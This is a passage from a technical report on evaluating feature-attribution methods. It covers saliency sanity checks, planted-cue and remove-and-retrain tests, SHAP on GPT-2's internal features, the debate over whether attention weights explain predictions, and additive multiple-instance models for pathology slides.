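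Noise seems to explain only a small part of the gap between methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, repeated the test after averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture, which removes much of the noise. The gradient methods did worse than before, but the largest gap in similarity between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. They also devised a version of the test that measures how much more disordered a map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. None of the ten methods did best across the four combinations of network and dataset.

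The test can also disagree with tests that alter the picture. Binder and colleagues replaced patches of photographs with blurred copies, starting with the patches that each map ranked highest. Guided Backprop and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) predicted the fall in the output much better than the gradient or integrated gradients did. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The result is evidence that Guided Backprop finds regions that matter, but weaker evidence that its map reflects the particular model, because an edge detector might also do well if the classifier relies on outlines.

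Researchers now tend to treat the test as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. One of the original findings has held up reasonably well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that every method that did not modify the gradients responded to randomised parameters.

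### Features that the model must rely on

An attribution map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong features. To detect this, experimenters plant a feature in the training data and check whether the scores find it, but it is hard to make sure that the model uses the planted feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared scores between models trained to give features different importance, and reported that some methods credit features that matter little. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this approach because, if an object and its background both predict the label, a model can rely on either, so the experimenter doesn't know which should score highly.

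In their own experiment, they randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels. Then they altered every photograph in one of the new classes by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring a region, or changing its brightness or hue. A model that ignores the alteration would be right only half of the time on average. They trained 100 networks, and 70 of them were right on more than 95% of test images, so these must have detected the alteration.

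For each of these networks, they measured the share of the absolute scores that fell inside the altered region $F$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}.$$

The expected share was close to 100%. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all fell short of this for at least some alterations. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. Randomly scattered scores would have a share of 40%, so SHAP's share was about halfway between chance and the expected result.

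The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can classify a picture as negative because the corner has no watermark, but a map seldom highlights an empty corner. Zhou and colleagues also tracked the scores during training. In this setup, a network must rely more on the alteration as its accuracy rises. The share of attribution that SHAP gave to watermarks rose consistently, but the trend was weak or noisy for other combinations of method and alteration.

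In another experiment, they kept each original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so that the birds became partly informative again. When the Shapley formula divides a nearly perfect classifier's accuracy between the alteration and the rest of the image, the alteration gets a share of at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% when $r = 0.8$. Many scores fell below this bound, including SHAP scores for alterations other than watermarks. This comparison is less decisive than the one with random labels, because SHAP divides the output for one image, whereas the bound comes from dividing accuracy over a whole dataset.

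Even with random labels, a share below 1 is not always a mistake. A network may compare a region with its surroundings to tell whether it is unusually bright. The surroundings then act like the second brain channel in $x_1 - x_2$, which carries no information about the target but helps the model to interpret the first, so scores outside the altered region would be correct. This objection applies less to the watermark results, because a watermark is easier to recognise by itself. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids such doubts by using fully synthetic settings, but acknowledges that these may look primitive compared with real data and the networks trained on it.

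Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A text model learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The model averages the words of a review using learned attention weights. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the total weight.

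### Cues that the user doesn't know about

In all these experiments, the tester knows which features to check, but an engineer usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on this cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as reliant if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to the cue's class, and as normal if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

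The researchers compared gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop maps from reliant and normal models. When a picture contained a visible cue that the tester knew about, the reliant models' maps revealed it. The maps were less effective when the cue was a blurred background. They could also wrongly suggest that a normal model relied on a cue. On pictures without the cue, the two kinds of model produced maps too similar to identify the reliant one conclusively.

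The study also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw other explanations and some saw only predictions. Participants who had not been warned about spurious cues did not detect the problem, whichever explanation they saw. SmoothGrad did not help those who had been warned either. The only explanation that helped them was a method that tests for a concept named by the user, and it helped only when the cue was visible.

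In the wolf and husky experiment, by contrast, most students noticed the snow after seeing LIME's maps. The snow filled much of the background, and some students had already suspected it. A small tag that is missing from the inspected picture is harder to notice, and a map of one picture cannot highlight something that isn't in it.

However, maps can contain evidence that people don't notice. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 200 networks on pictures of simple shapes, 100 that relied on a cue and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell from a single heat map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on maps from 60 other networks, where guessing would be right half of the time.

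| Planted cue | Accuracy on all pictures | Accuracy on pictures of the cue's class with the cue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise over the whole picture | 72% | 86% |

The last column shows that the maps differ even when the cue is absent, perhaps because a network that relies on the cue responds to its absence. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures as hard to interpret. In a toy task, perfect maps scored 1.000 on the measure for known cues, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965. Their own method has a practical limitation, because the classifier learned from maps of networks already known to rely on the cue, and an engineer who doesn't know the cue has no such examples.

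More recent studies vary how much the model relies on the cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and a growing fraction of the training images contained a patch that served as a shortcut to the answer "dog". It then tested the networks on pictures of ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the top-scoring 10% of pixels fell inside the patch. This is a positive result for the paper's own method, not for one of the standard scores.

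*Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in images, with one colour for each class, and tests whether the scores of real concepts fall as the network loses accuracy on images without the block. It measures this with a correlation across four levels of planting. With four points, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, so only a very regular trend would count as good evidence.

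### Removing features and training again

Planted features require a modified dataset. Researchers more often test scores on the original data by blanking out the top-scoring features and measuring how far the output falls. The main objection is that the blanked inputs are out-of-distribution. A photograph with black patches or a sentence with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the output. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, cite evidence that such artefacts can distort how insertion and deletion tests rank methods. Binder and colleagues blurred the patches, which makes the images less unusual but doesn't remove the problem.

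Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a more thorough remedy called remove-and-retrain. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure and applies it to its own maps. The tester removes the top-scoring pixels, say 10% or 50%, from every training image and trains a new classifier on the result. If the scores identified the important pixels, the new classifier should be much less accurate. Images with missing pixels are not unusual inputs for this classifier, because it was trained only on such images.

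However, the test now measures a different model. The new model may use another feature that works equally well, as in Au and colleagues' experiment with copied groups. Zhou and colleagues point out that the test would then wrongly suggest that the removed feature didn't matter.

Remove-and-retrain can even rank the less faithful of two explanations higher. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical columns that predict the label perfectly, $x_3$ is noise, and the model uses only $x_1$. A score that is faithful to this model gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ zero, so if two features are removed, the second must be chosen at random. Half of the time $x_2$ remains and the retrained model is perfectly accurate. Conditional Shapley values give $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal credit, although the model never uses $x_2$. Removing the top two features by that score leaves only noise, so accuracy always falls to chance. The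 test therefore measures whether the scores locate the information about the target, which is useful to know about a dataset but doesn't show what a particular model uses.

### A high score by a different internal route

Strange inputs can also make a good test result misleading. In an insertion test, a partly restored picture may bring back the original prediction by activating parts of the network that played no role in producing it from the full picture. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting. Shanklin and colleagues mentioned, but left out of their framework, the view that a faithful explanation should reflect the model's internal computation as well as its outputs. Zhang and McMillan's study provides a test for this kind of faithfulness.

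To test whether rerouting can occur, the researchers built a method that only maximises the insertion score. It adjusts a nested series of masks, which keep between 10% and 90% of the picture, until the classifier is as confident as possible in its original answer. It then averages the masks to make the heat map. When they gave this optimiser an all-black image, it still produced the requested class for at least 92.8% of targets on every network they tried. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the evidence must have come from the pattern of masking.

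They then tested ordinary photographs for rerouting. A convolutional network's last block of filters has hundreds of channels, each of which responds to some pattern. For each photograph, the researchers switched off the channel whose loss hurt the original prediction most, then the next, and so on until the predicted probability had fallen below half. They called this set of channels $S$ and repeated the insertion test with $S$ switched off. The result is the ratio

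$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion area with } S \text{ switched off}}{\text{insertion area with the network intact}}.$$

A high ratio means that the network hardly needed the channels behind the original prediction when it processed the restored pictures. The following results are for the VGG16 network on 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Insertion area (high is good) | Deletion area (low is good) | $\rho$ (low is good) |
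|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 |
| Insertion optimiser | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 |
| Insertion optimiser with a constraint | 0.512 | 0.117 | 0.360 |

The optimiser had by far the best insertion score, and 79% of that score remained after the channels that supported the original prediction were switched off. On a second network, ResNet50, the figure was 82%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen channels left almost every method's score intact, so the size of $S$ doesn't explain the differences. The constraint in the last row blocks any adjustment that would move the network's internal activity further from its activity on the original photograph. It reduced the ratio to the level of ordinary methods and kept some of the gain in insertion score.

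This shows that a high insertion score is not enough to establish faithfulness to the internal computation, but not that the standard methods suffer from rerouting. Their ratios in the main comparison ranged from 0.36 to 0.46, which is unsurprising when the missing channels also cut the original prediction to less than half. The unconstrained optimiser also had a poor deletion score, so running both output tests would have given a warning.

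The ratio also has limitations. Setting channels to zero can put the network into an unnatural state, just as blanking pixels makes a picture unnatural. Zhang and McMillan also give no threshold above which a ratio counts as a failure. On a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, they switched off patches instead of channels. The optimiser's ratio was 0.453, slightly lower than the 0.467 and 0.462 of two established methods. The black-image test still exposed the optimiser, with a success rate of 99.5%.

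### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

Researchers also apply attribution scores to units inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. This report uses "internal features" for these patterns, to distinguish them from parts of the input. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP identifies the internal features that affect a model's behaviour.

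The researchers used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 internal features. They first trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The linear version was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output, and averaged these scores over 2,000 sentences.

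To measure the real effects, they increased one internal feature of GPT-2 at a time at the last word of a sentence and recorded how far the model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. They did this for 116 features that were active in at least 5% of sentences and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects, first ignoring signs and then including them. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after correction for the number of tests in each half of the study.

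| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP scores were weakly related to how much an internal feature mattered and unrelated to whether it pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The probe's learned weights indicated direction much better. When the researchers repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, none of the 80 results for the linear probe remained significant after correction across all draws. Each draw is small, so this suggests low statistical power more than a lack of effect.

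The result for direction has a simpler explanation than a failure of SHAP. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the averaged SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \bar{b}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences being explained and $\bar{b}_j$ is its average over 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the explained sentences, its score is −0.04 when the background average happens to be 0.52 and +0.04 when it happens to be 0.48. The sign of such a score would say little about direction even if the probe matched GPT-2 perfectly.

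The weights avoid this problem and also suit the intervention, because increasing a feature by a set amount tests the slope of the output, and a weight is a slope. But these weights belong to a probe trained separately from GPT-2, so their success is not evidence about weights a model uses to make its own predictions.

Scores for single sentences don't have the averaging problem. In 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off internal features one at a time and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP scores. Among features that were active in the sentence, the correlation, taking direction into account, was 0.144 for the linear probe, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. This is an improvement, but the correlation is still weak. SHAP's scores are exact for a linear probe, but GPT-2 may not use the internal features in the way the probe does, which may partly explain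 the weak correlation. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because researchers want such scores to explain the language model. It is a stricter test than asking whether SHAP describes the function it was applied to.

They also edited sentences so that the source of a change was known. In 100 pairs they added a clause such as "it was" followed by a positive or negative word, and in another 100 they deleted the only such word. They then compared an internal feature whose activity had changed with one chosen at random. SHAP gave the changed feature the higher score 79% of the time after an addition, but only 52% of the time after a deletion (chance is 50%). The researchers conclude that the scores detect presence better than absence, as Zhou and colleagues found for watermarks. However, the averaged scores also reached 79% for additions. Because these are the same for every sentence, they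 can't respond to a particular edit, and their success may only show that the added clauses affect internal features that generally have high scores.

On the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but none had a correlation above 0.28 with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their scores are right. Methods also often disagree, and Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. They also note that people can manipulate models to make the explanations misleading.

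### How far the failures extend

These experiments show that particular methods fail under particular conditions. Guided Backprop was insensitive to the model on ordinary photographs but not on pictures with two objects, and SHAP tracked a network's growing reliance on a watermark but not on most other alterations. The results therefore don't show that every post-hoc score is uninformative, or that a method that worked on one model will work on the next. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a model, developers train similar models that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

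## Attention weights as explanations

Some networks compute numbers that look like importance scores while they make a prediction. The best known are attention weights. A network with attention turns each item of its input, such as a word or an image patch, into a list of numbers called a hidden vector. It then averages these vectors, using weights that it has learned to compute. If $h_k$ is the hidden vector of item $k$, and $u_k$ is the raw score that a small part of the network gives it, then

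$$a_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad \hat{y} = g(z).$$

The weights $a_k$ are positive and add up to 1, and another layer $g$ turns the average $z$ into the prediction. *Continual Multiple Instance Learning for Hematologic Disease Diagnosis* (Ebrahimi, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to diagnose blood diseases from 500 images of white blood cells per patient.

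*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review by Innani, You and colleagues (2026), classes attention as an intrinsic explanation because attention weights are part of the model's own calculation. However, a weight used in the calculation does not necessarily measure how much the weighted feature contributes to the output.

### A large weight with a small contribution

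Suppose the last layer is $g(z) = 3z_1 - z_2$ and the input has two items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (1, 2) | (7, 1) |
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Last layer applied to this vector alone | 1 | 20 |
| Contribution (weight times the row above) | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Removal effect | −17.1 | 1.9 |

The prediction is 2.9, and item 2 contributes more than two thirds of it with a ninth of item 1's weight. This is because the two parts of item 1's vector nearly cancel in the last layer, while item 2's vector has a large first part that the layer triples. The effects of removing each item differ from both the weights and the contributions. If item 1 is removed, item 2 gets all the weight and the prediction rises to 20, even though item 1's contribution is positive.

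The contributions are at least well defined here, because the last layer is linear. With a nonlinear layer, the prediction doesn't split into one term per item.

A further difficulty is that a hidden vector can contain information about more than one word. In many text models, a recurrent network reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector at the word "was" may also contain information about "waste" three words later. Even an exact measure of that vector's contribution would not measure the contribution of the word "was". This may be why the articles in Zhou and colleagues' altered beer reviews received little more than their share of the attention, although only the articles revealed the label.

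### The dispute over text models

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights behave as an explanation should. Most of their models were recurrent networks, trained for tasks such as classifying film reviews, answering questions and finding diagnoses in hospital notes.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the gradient and with the effect of leaving out each word. Average rank correlations ranged across datasets from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with the leave-one-out effects. In simpler models that compute each hidden vector from only one word, the correlation with the gradient was 0.48 to 0.84, which fits the idea that mixing words in the hidden vectors lowers the correlation. But part of this agreement arises because they held the attention fixed when they computed the gradient, so each word's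 gradient in the simpler models contains its attention weight as a factor.

Their better-known experiment left the trained network and its hidden vectors alone and replaced only the weights. For each text, they searched for weights $\tilde{a}$ as different as possible from the original $a$ that barely changed the prediction:

$$\max_{\tilde{a}}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde{a}, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{a}) - \hat{y}(a)| \leq 0.01.$$

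For question answering, the limit on the change in output was 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words, and the search for alternative weights often came close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative on "was", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 for "positive" both times. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words seem to be decisive in these notes, and moving the attention away from them changed the prediction.

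The two-item example suggests how this can happen. If item 2's vector were (2, 5), the last layer would give 1 for either item alone, and every possible set of weights would produce the same prediction. When many hidden vectors would each give the same prediction, changing which of them the model averages has little effect on the output. The average film review in this dataset has 179 words, and the output is one number. To produce a given output, the 179 weights must be nonnegative and satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the output.

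In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but dispute the replacement experiment. They argue that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a model could learn to produce such weights. They also object that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention may provide one explanation even if it isn't the only one.

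They therefore trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention, by minimising

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\tilde{y}, \hat{y}) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{a}\,\|\,a).$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' predictions, the second rewards a difference in attention, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The method worked on all four datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter kept. The imitators had nearly the same accuracy as the originals, their predictions differed by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and their attention diverged by 0.41 to 0.51. These differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for single texts, but a network can evidently learn them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that this is a reason for caution for anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of a model.

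Two other experiments are relevant to that concession. On two news datasets, networks that gave every word equal weight did almost as well as networks with learned attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter then dropped those datasets, because an attention layer that a model doesn't need is a poor test case. They also gave fixed attention weights to a small network that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and measured how well it learned the task. The scores below are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1.

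| Weights given to the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four datasets, so they are far from arbitrary. (The imitators in this test came from a more extreme setting, with divergences of 0.58 to 0.65.) But like remove-and-retrain, this test shows which words are informative about the target, not how the original network used them.

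The imitators don't settle whether attention is faithful either. An imitator is a different network with its own hidden vectors, so each network's attention could accurately record its own calculation. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also points out that without knowing the plausible explanations for a dataset, one can't tell whether an imitator has found a misleading explanation or another good one. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train imitators with different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

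Jain and Wallace's original experiment is more informative about a single model because it changes only the weights. It shows that for many texts, the prediction does not depend on the pattern in the heat map. The words may still strongly affect the prediction through the hidden vectors.

By 2026, the case against reading raw attention as a faithful score had become standard. Sarpong and Commey describe attention as not uniquely identified by a model's output, and report that two other methods have become standard for transformers, the networks behind current language models. One is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices $A^{(\ell)}$ of all $L$ layers:

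$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big).$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the information each position keeps from the previous layer. Rollout traces how attention mixes positions, but it still uses only attention weights, so it would not detect the cancellation in the two-item example. The other method extends layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

Recent studies of language models also find attention a poor guide to behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a certain word. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, "Do not" received an average attention of 0.006 both when the model obeyed and when it failed. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five interventions, and the one that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Both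 studies average over many attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own weights, so a few heads could still be informative.

### Attention maps of tissue slides

In pathology, people still use attention maps as evidence. A digitised tissue slide is too large to process whole, so software cuts it into thousands of patches. Pathologists usually label the slide as a whole, for instance as tumour or normal, not each patch. Multiple-instance learning trains a model from these slide labels, and the standard version takes an attention-weighted average of the patches' hidden vectors. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, note that users often interpret the patches with the highest attention as diagnostically important, although the reliability of these explanations "remains an open question".

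One reason for doubt is that *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false positives in the attention maps of slides without tumours. The display contributes to this by rescaling the weights so that the highest on every slide becomes 1 and the lowest 0, which makes some patch look alarming even if nothing is wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a significance test that compares a high-attention patch with a similar patch of normal tissue, and corrects for using the data to choose which patches to compare. This test can show that a patch is unusual, but not that the model relied on it.

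Removing patches tests reliance more directly, and it needs no neutral value because these models accept any number of patches. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, did this with nine datasets and nine model designs. Keeping only the patches with the highest attention lowered the models' average score by 0.078, while keeping only random patches lowered it by 0.180. Removing the high-attention patches lowered it by only 0.033.

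Li and Su treat the small effect of removal as a failure of attention, but their data suggest that redundancy among patches could also explain it. In a breast tissue dataset, 73% of the slides had at least two separate sets of eight patches that were each enough to preserve the prediction. As in the OR model, removing one set may have little effect even if the model uses both. The loss from keeping only the top patches is stronger evidence against attention, since small sufficient sets did exist and the top patches often weren't one of them. Li and Su's remedy is to train the model together with a patch selector. Removing the selected patches then causes a loss of 0.176, partly because the new model has learned to depend on a small selection.

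### Patch scores that add up

*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why a patch's attention weight does not measure its contribution to a slide's prediction. The weight has no sign to show whether the patch counts for or against a diagnosis, so harmless tissue that resembles cancer can get a high weight because it counts against cancer. A patch also has the same weight for every possible diagnosis, although it may support one and oppose another. Finally, two patches with moderate weights can together decide the prediction once the last layer combines them.

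Their solution changes the order of two steps. The standard model adds up the weighted vectors and then applies the last layer $g$, while the additive model applies $g$ to each weighted vector and then adds up the results:

$$g\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big) \quad \longrightarrow \quad \sum_k g(a_k h_k).$$

Each patch now contributes positively or negatively to each diagnosis, and these contributions add up exactly to the model's raw score for that diagnosis. Sum-of-Parts, which uses attention to choose and weight groups of features, has the same additive form.

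With the change, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.0% on slides of lymph nodes and was about the same or better on lung and kidney cancers, although the paper gives no error bars. The contributions also agreed better with a pathologist's outlines of tumours than the same model's attention did (0.42 against 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect). This agreement measures plausibility. An example more relevant to faithfulness is a healthy slide that the model classified as malignant, where the contributions attributed the error to germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes.

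Javed and colleagues also prove that a patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value. This holds only if each patch keeps its weight when others are missing, but the model computes the weights by comparing all the patches present. The two-item example is already additive because its last layer is linear. If an empty input scores 0 and the model recomputes the weights after each removal, item 1 has a Shapley value of −8.05 and a contribution of 0.9, while item 2 has a Shapley value of 10.95 and a contribution of 2.

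The additive form can also lose accuracy when patches interact. Javed and colleagues found no practical example of this, but a later synthetic test provides an example.

### Training attention with a counterfactual penalty

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, keep the standard model and change how it learns its attention. During training, they add a second attention module that shares the hidden vectors and the last layer with the first. Its task is to find a small change in attention that would weaken the case for the correct diagnosis. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the raw attention scores of the two modules for $N$ patches, $F(u)$ and $F(u')$ the resulting scores for each diagnosis, and $y$ the correct one. Training minimises

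$$\mathrm{CE}\big(F(u), y\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{CE}\big(F(u) - F(u'), y\big) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} |u_k - u'_k|,$$

where CE, the cross-entropy, is small when its first argument strongly favours $y$. The first term rewards correct predictions, the second rewards a gap between the modules on the correct diagnosis, and the third keeps their attention similar. (Another version uses a different measure of similarity.) The first module should then emphasise patches that support the diagnosis, and the second those that count against it.

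Chraki and colleagues tested this on bags of handwritten digits, where the labelling rule determines which digits are evidence. In "Adjacent Pairs", a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In "Four Bags", the class depends on whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. The table shows, out of 100, how well each model classified the bags and how well its scores picked out the supporting digits, then supporting and opposing digits on average. The perturbation score comes from running the standard model on one digit at a time.

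| Task | Model and score | Classifying bags | Supporting digits | Supporting and opposing digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent Pairs | Standard, attention | 85.7 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| | Standard, perturbation | 85.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| | Additive, contributions | 81.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| | CAR-MIL, attention | 94.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| Four Bags | Standard, attention | 99.1 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| | Standard, perturbation | 99.1 | 87.9 | 87.7 |
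| | Additive, contributions | 97.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| | CAR-MIL, attention | 99.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

On Four Bags, CAR-MIL was no better than ordinary attention at finding supporting digits. Its advantage was in finding opposing evidence (last column), for which it has a second set of trained weights. The standard model has only one set, so low attention has to stand for opposing evidence. On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL found more of the supporting digits, but it also classified the bags better, so its attention may have improved because it had learned the rule better.

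The additive model did worst at classifying Adjacent Pairs, where a digit matters only in combination with another. Its contributions also matched the supporting digits less well than ordinary attention did, although they are the exact terms of its prediction. The benchmark measures agreement with the labelling rule, but if a model has learned the rule badly, a faithful explanation of its predictions should differ from the rule.

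On real slides, Chraki and colleagues removed patches from most to least important and tracked the model's confidence in its correct predictions. Confidence fell smoothly with CAR-MIL but unevenly with the standard model, and they interpret the smooth fall as a sign of faithful attention. An uneven curve would be expected when weights have no sign, because a patch with a high weight may count against the diagnosis, and removing it then raises confidence, as removing item 1 did in the two-item example.

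The two curves also use different scores. CAR-MIL's patches were ranked by the difference between their weights in the two modules, which distinguishes support from opposition, while the standard model's were ranked by attention alone. The smoother curve is good evidence that this difference ranks patches well. Testing whether the training made the attention weights themselves more faithful would require removing CAR-MIL's patches in order of their weights in the first module.

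## Models that predict with a weighted sum over feature groups

Researchers have also built additive models for table columns, photographs and text. These models fit the formula for self-attributing networks, $f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h(x_{G_i})$, which multiplies each group's prediction by an aggregation weight and sums the results. They differ in how they form the groups and where the weights come from, and these choices affect how accurate the model can be.

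### Designs before Sum-of-Parts

The general form comes from the self-explaining neural networks that Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018. A term in these networks can be a part of the input or a concept, such as an object in a picture or the picture's resemblance to a typical example. People are supposed to read the weights like the coefficients of a linear model. Because a network could encode its whole prediction in one weight, they added a training penalty on weights that change quickly between similar inputs. A weight on a concept doesn't show which pixels mattered, since the network may compute the concept from the whole picture. Self-attributing networks instead compute each term $h$ from a stated subset of the input, so the term depends only on that subset.

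Neural additive models (2021) use the smallest possible groups. Each feature has its own small network, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs, $\sum_i h_i(x_i)$, with every weight fixed at 1. A lender could plot the function for income to see how predicted risk changes with it. However, the model can't represent interactions between features. If the four possible inputs to the AND model $x_1x_2$ are equally common, the best additive approximation by squared error is $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, which is wrong by ¼ on all four. One network per feature is also practical for a table with 20 columns but not for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values. Related models allow a single term to depend on a pair of features or a cluster of columns.

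BagNet (2019) divides a photograph into fixed patches. A convolutional network makes a prediction from each patch, and the model averages the results, so all patches have the same weight. Pixels can interact within a patch, but the average does not depend on how the patches are arranged. If recognising a bicycle required checking that two wheels stand side by side, a patch too small to contain both would not be enough.

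FRESH (2020), a method for text, uses a single group. It takes the attention weights of a trained transformer, keeps the 20% of words with the highest weights, and trains a second transformer to predict from those words. The second transformer receives only the selected words, though attention may poorly reflect which words mattered to the first. The group's contribution is the whole prediction, so the explanation doesn't rank the words within the group.

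Two other designs keep one score per feature but allow interactions. XDNN removes the bias terms, which are constants that the layers of a network normally add. Without them, the output of a ReLU network is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

so each pixel's contribution is its value times the gradient. The gradient acts as the weight and depends on the whole picture. SASANet (2023) is a Shapley-based variant, which trains a network so that the scores in its sum equal the Shapley values of its own output. The lower bounds on insertion and deletion error apply to both designs, because they hold for any set of single-feature scores.

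You and colleagues compared three of these models on ImageNet-S, a collection of photographs with labelled objects. BagNet had an error rate of 50.1%, FRESH 53.7% and XDNN 87.1%, compared with 9.7% for a vision transformer that used the whole picture. These figures probably overstate how much the designs themselves increase error, because BagNet and XDNN use different networks from the transformer, and the main experiments limit models to their top 20% of features. The researchers also tested FRESH without its second transformer. They passed the selected patches to the original transformer instead, which had not learned to work with so few patches.

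### How Sum-of-Parts makes a prediction

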